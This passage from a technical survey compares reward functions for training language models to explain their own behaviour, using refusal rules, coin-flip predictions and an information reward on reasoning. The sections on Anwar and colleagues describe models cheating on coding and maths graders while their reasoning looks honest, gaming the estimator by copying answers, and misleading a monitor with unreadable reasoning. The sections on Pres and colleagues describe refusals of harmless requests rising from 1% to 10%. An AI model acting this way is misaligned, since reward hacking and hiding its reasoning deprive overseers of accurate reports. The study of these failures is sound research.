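This is highest when *p* equals the share of heads in the flips. Pres and colleagues first trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate 100 named coins, whose chances of heads ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, and gave it the correct chance for 50 of them. They then used the reward on 40 of the other coins and kept the last 10 for testing.

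They measured the fit between the stated chances and the model's own flips with *R*², which is 1 if every stated chance is right and 0 if the statements are no better than giving the average for every coin. The fit rose from −0.23 to 0.65 on the 40 coins and from 0.24 to 0.64 on the 10 test coins. A model that had seen the correct chances for the 40 coins reached 0.62 on the test coins, so the model learned about as much from its own flips as it would have from the correct chances.

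Ten coins are a small sample, and the model's statements were far from exact. Their fit to the test coins' true chances was 0.63, which corresponds to a typical error of about 15 percentage points. An error of that size, such as stating 65% for a fair coin, loses 0.07 bits per flip.

In the refusal task, the explanation is a rule in ordinary language, so there is no such formula. The model states how it handles a category of requests, such as those involving privacy, and separately responds to a request from that category. Each of the eight LLM jurors then gives a probability that the response complies with the rule, and the reward is the average of these probabilities. Pres and colleagues can use this reward to train the rules, the responses or both.

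At first, the model's rules collapsed into the same vague principle, such as "be safe", for every category. Scoring explanations by whether responses comply with them strongly encourages this, as the refusing chatbot shows. If a judge reads explanations A and B as promises to refuse the requests they cover and answer the rest, 880 of the 1,000 responses comply with A and 920 comply with B. All 1,000 might comply with "I try to be safe".

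Part of the problem was that the categories came from a list of overlapping principles, which ranged from broad goals such as minimizing harm to narrow ones such as not encouraging self-harm. Besides asking for specific criteria, Pres and colleagues merged the principles into ten separate categories and told the jurors to reject any rule that wasn't relevant to the request.

These measures made the rules more specific, but not always more relevant. For example, one user asked the model to check whether university applicants, especially those from minorities, would fit in culturally. The untrained model's rule prohibited discriminatory content, but the model offered to help anyway, and no juror judged the response compliant. After training on the rules, the model still helped, but its new rule prohibited only things like recipes for explosives, and all eight jurors judged the response compliant.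 After training on the responses instead, the model kept much the same rule and refused the request.

Pres and colleagues used 400 borderline requests to test whether the rules helped prediction. Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted whether the model would refuse each request, with and without the model's rule. The table shows its accuracy; the figures with the rule are calculated from the other two columns.

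| What the training changed | Accuracy without the rule | Accuracy with the rule | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0% | 70.6% | −0.09 |
| Rules | 73.2% | 94.9% | 0.81 |
| Responses | 78.5% | 72.3% | −0.29 |

After the model was trained on the rules, Gemini predicted almost all of its responses correctly. After it was trained on the responses, NSG fell to −0.29, although Gemini's accuracy with the rule was slightly higher than before training. NSG fell because the responses had become more like those of any cautious chatbot, so Gemini could predict more of them without the rule. If accuracy without the rule had stayed at 73.0%, NSG would have been −0.03, a little better than for the untrained model.

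The 0.81 may also overstate what the trained rules explain. Many of them prohibit only extreme harms, which suggests to a reader that the model will help with almost everything else. If the model answers most borderline requests, the statement "I nearly always help" might produce much of the same gain. Reporting accuracy separately for refused and answered requests would show how much the rules help a reader tell them apart.

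In another test by Pres and colleagues, Gemini read a rule and wrote new requests that the model should refuse or answer under that rule. Training on the rules raised the model's refusal rate on requests it should refuse from 36% to 92%. This test has a similar weakness, because a rule that prohibits only extreme harms leads Gemini to write extreme requests. One asked how to engineer a deadly virus, which most chatbots would refuse to explain whatever their stated rule.

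Training on the responses made the model safer, reducing the share of harmful requests in HarmBench that succeeded from 15% to 0.5%. But the model also refused 10% of harmless requests, up from 1%, which Pres and colleagues describe as a small shift. Training on both rules and responses gave an NSG of 0.66 and a success rate of 3.5% for harmful requests.

The same method did little for Qwen3-8B, whose rules still predicted its refusals poorly after training. The model complied with nearly all the training requests, so the jurors approved of most responses from the start and had few refusals to test a rule against. A vague rule about refusals could therefore receive the same reward as a precise one. Pres and colleagues recommend adding requests close to the boundary between answering and refusing, so that the data contain both.

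### Rewarding information in the reasoning

Anwar and colleagues reward a model for reasoning that carries information about its own output. For each prompt *x*, the model writes 16 pieces of reasoning *z*₁, …, *z*₁₆, each followed by an output. The estimated information for output *oᵢ* is

$$\hat I_i=\log\pi(o_i\mid z_i,x)-\log\frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16}\pi(o_i\mid z_k,x),$$

where π is the model's own probability. The first term is high if the reasoning makes the output likely, and the second is low if the other 15 pieces of reasoning would have made it unlikely. Reasoning earns nothing if it would fit any output equally well.

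Because the average includes the output's own reasoning, the estimate can't exceed log 16, which is 4 bits. Anwar and colleagues then divide it by the length of the output and use

$$\min(a\hat I_i,\,b)$$

as the reward. The constants *a* and *b* put it on the same scale as the other rewards. In the coding experiment, for example, *a* was 20 and *b* was 0.5. Once the reward reaches its cap *b*, the model gains nothing from further information, which also limits how much it can gain by exploiting the estimate.

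The experiments tested the reward on tasks that a model could cheat on. In the coding task, the model could write a program that passed the two tests it had seen but did not solve the problem. In a mathematics task, the grader accepted any negative number as correct. Without the information reward, models often learned to cheat while writing reasoning that looked honest, and a penalty for suspicious-looking reasoning made this worse. With the information reward, the monitor's judgments mostly stayed accurate and the models cheated much less. In a third task, translating theorems into a formal language, the reward reduced cheating but did not eliminate it.

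A model could also earn this reward without becoming more transparent. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the output, so the reward is zero on a question that the model always answers the same way. The refusing chatbot could earn at most 0.469 bits per request, but it could earn one bit if it tossed a fair coin to decide whether to refuse and announced the result in its reasoning. Copying the output into the reasoning could also raise the reward, provided that the 16 outputs differ.

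Anwar and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b on difficult science questions to see whether a model would do either. In some prompts, they told the model that the grader rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable. In others, they described the estimator and how to exploit it.

| Reward | Prompt | Reasoning with two or more copies of the answer | Estimated information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | Ordinary | 0.6% | 0.039 |
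| Task only | Describes the estimator | 2.0% | 0.041 |
| Information | Ordinary | 3.8% | 0.051 |
| Information | Describes the estimator | 26.0% | 0.058 |
| Information | Predictable answers rewarded | 55.1% | 0.064 |

An LLM judge found deliberate attempts to exploit the grading in at most about 1% of responses, and Anwar and colleagues conclude that current models don't seem to game the reward. However, under the information reward, the estimate rises with the share of copied answers, from 0.051 to 0.064. That increase is about as large as the one the reward produced under the ordinary prompt. Repeating an answer doesn't make reasoning dishonest, but part of the measured information may come from copies that don't help a monitor understand how the model reached its answer.

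Variety was measured by how much the outputs to the same question overlap. The overlap was 0.78 under the ordinary prompt and 0.76 to 0.77 under the other two, so telling the model about the grading made its outputs only slightly more varied. All three figures come from models trained on the information reward, so showing whether that reward increases variety would require a comparison with models trained on the task reward alone.

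Because π is the model's own probability, the model can also earn the reward with reasoning that only it understands. Anwar and colleagues tried to provoke this by rewarding a model for solving simple equations while making the monitor expect a wrong answer. In one of five runs with a small model, the reasoning became unreadable to the monitor. That run had by far the highest estimated information, but the model could no longer solve the equations. In three other runs, the model partly misled the monitor, for example by writing down mistakes that it ignored in its answer. Calculating the probabilities with the monitor's LLM instead would remove the reward for reasoning that only the model understands, but Anwar and colleagues expect that to make training harder and did not try it.

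*RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar reward in pretraining. The model writes a thought before predicting the next token, and the reward is how much the thought increases that token's log probability. The token comes from an existing text, so the model can't raise the reward by changing the outcome.

### Rewarding better human decisions

The closest thing to an explainer trained on a proper score for human readers comes from Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*. Their explanations help people judge whether a text was written by a person or an AI, so the readers are predicting a fact about the text, not the behaviour of an explained model. The reward is

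$$\max(1+\ln q,\,-5),$$

where *q* is the estimated probability that a person who reads the explanation decides correctly. The lower limit stops a few extreme estimates from dominating the training.

To estimate *q*, Shu and colleagues collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers and trained a small predictor on them. They then trained Qwen 3.6 to write hints that raised the reward, and tested the hints on 693 new people, who were right 63.7% of the time. People were right 55.1% of the time with hints from the best alternative method, and 51.0% of the time with hints that an LLM judge had preferred.

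The best alternative used the same reward but took its 21,263 decisions from an LLM imitating people. The LLM was right 76.4% of the time, while the volunteers were close to chance, so its decisions were a poor guide to which hints people needed. This is strong evidence against replacing people with LLM simulators in training, at least when the LLM can already do the task.

Each hint had to begin with "Look for" and could not state a verdict, but its wording could still suggest one. Pointing out "neatly balanced emotional contrasts" makes a text sound artificial, while mentioning informal language makes it sound human. The trained hints may therefore help people partly by passing on the explainer's own verdict.

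Shu and colleagues chose the logarithm to penalize hints that mislead nearly everyone. They note that it ranks hints in the same order as *q*, apart from the lower limit. That is true when the right answer is known, but an explainer writing hints for a new text doesn't know it. Suppose the explainer is 70% sure that an AI wrote the text. It would maximize the expected share of correct decisions, at 70%, by persuading every reader that the text is artificial. It would maximize the expected log reward by persuading only 70% of readers, which lowers the expected share of correct decisions to 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. The log reward therefore trains an uncertain explainer to leave its readers divided, even though the stated goal is the number of correct decisions.

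Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *ComplLLM*, use the value of information itself as a reward. Their LLM reads a document, such as a radiology report, together with another system's recommendation, and lists findings that the recommendation has missed. For each case, the reward is

$$\frac{u(\text{best action given findings and recommendation})-u(\text{best action given recommendation})}{\text{largest improvement the method found for that case}},$$

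where *u* is the payoff once the true state is known. The LLM earns 1 for an empty list if no findings would help, and nothing for findings that the document doesn't support. That last condition addresses a weakness of pure prediction scores, which don't penalize a false statement that leaves the forecast unchanged.

The denominator depends on the true state, which can distort the incentive in the same way as a skill score calculated case by case. If the payoff is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one, the distortion disappears because the largest improvement is always 1. The researchers report that the method improved the decisions of both people and LLMs in controlled studies.

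### The same explanations under each reward

The table compares the rewards on one case, the refusing chatbot. It includes A, B and two more explanations. One is "I try to be safe", which leaves the simulator's forecast at 10%. The other states whether the chatbot will refuse the request. The column for judged agreement is again based on reading A and B as strict rules, and the last column is based on an unchecked refusal being 5 times as bad as a check.

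| Explanation | Correct predictions | Judged agreement | Log score (bits) | Information (bits) | Value for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I try to be safe" | 0.90 | 1.00 | −0.469 | 0 | 0 |
| Explanation A | 0.90 | 0.88 | −0.276 | 0.193 | 0.25 |
| Explanation B | 0.92 | 0.92 | −0.400 | 0.069 | 0.08 |
| Announcement | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.469 | 0.40 |

Judged agreement is the only reward that favours the vague explanation over both A and B, and Pres and colleagues got vague rules before they added their safeguards. A reward for correct predictions gives an explainer no reason to prefer A to the vague explanation. Such a reward could therefore fail to credit many useful explanations early in training, when none of them yet changes the simulator's prediction. The other three rewards increase with such partial progress.

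Every reward gives the highest score, or a share of it, to an explanation that simply announces the model's output, so the experiment has to be designed to prevent such leaks. Pres and colleagues have the model state its rule without seeing the request or its response. Hase and Potts test the explanation on a different question, although with cues the model can predict which question that will be. In Anwar and colleagues' experiments, the reasoning comes just before the output, so nothing prevents the model from announcing the output in its reasoning.

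Neither the table nor the published results can show which reward trains the best explainer, because the experiments use different models, tasks and measures of success, from the geometric mean to the accuracy of human readers. Nobody appears to have compared training the same explainer on correct predictions with training it on a proper score. Shu and colleagues leave to future work a comparison of their log reward with a direct reward for correct decisions.

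Such a comparison need not be expensive. Hase and Potts provide a small version of their experiment that costs about $6 and takes two and a half hours. By default, their simulator answers with a single letter without reasoning first, so a tester could reward the logarithm of that letter's probability instead of scoring the prediction as right or wrong. The cues, questions and explained model could stay the same.
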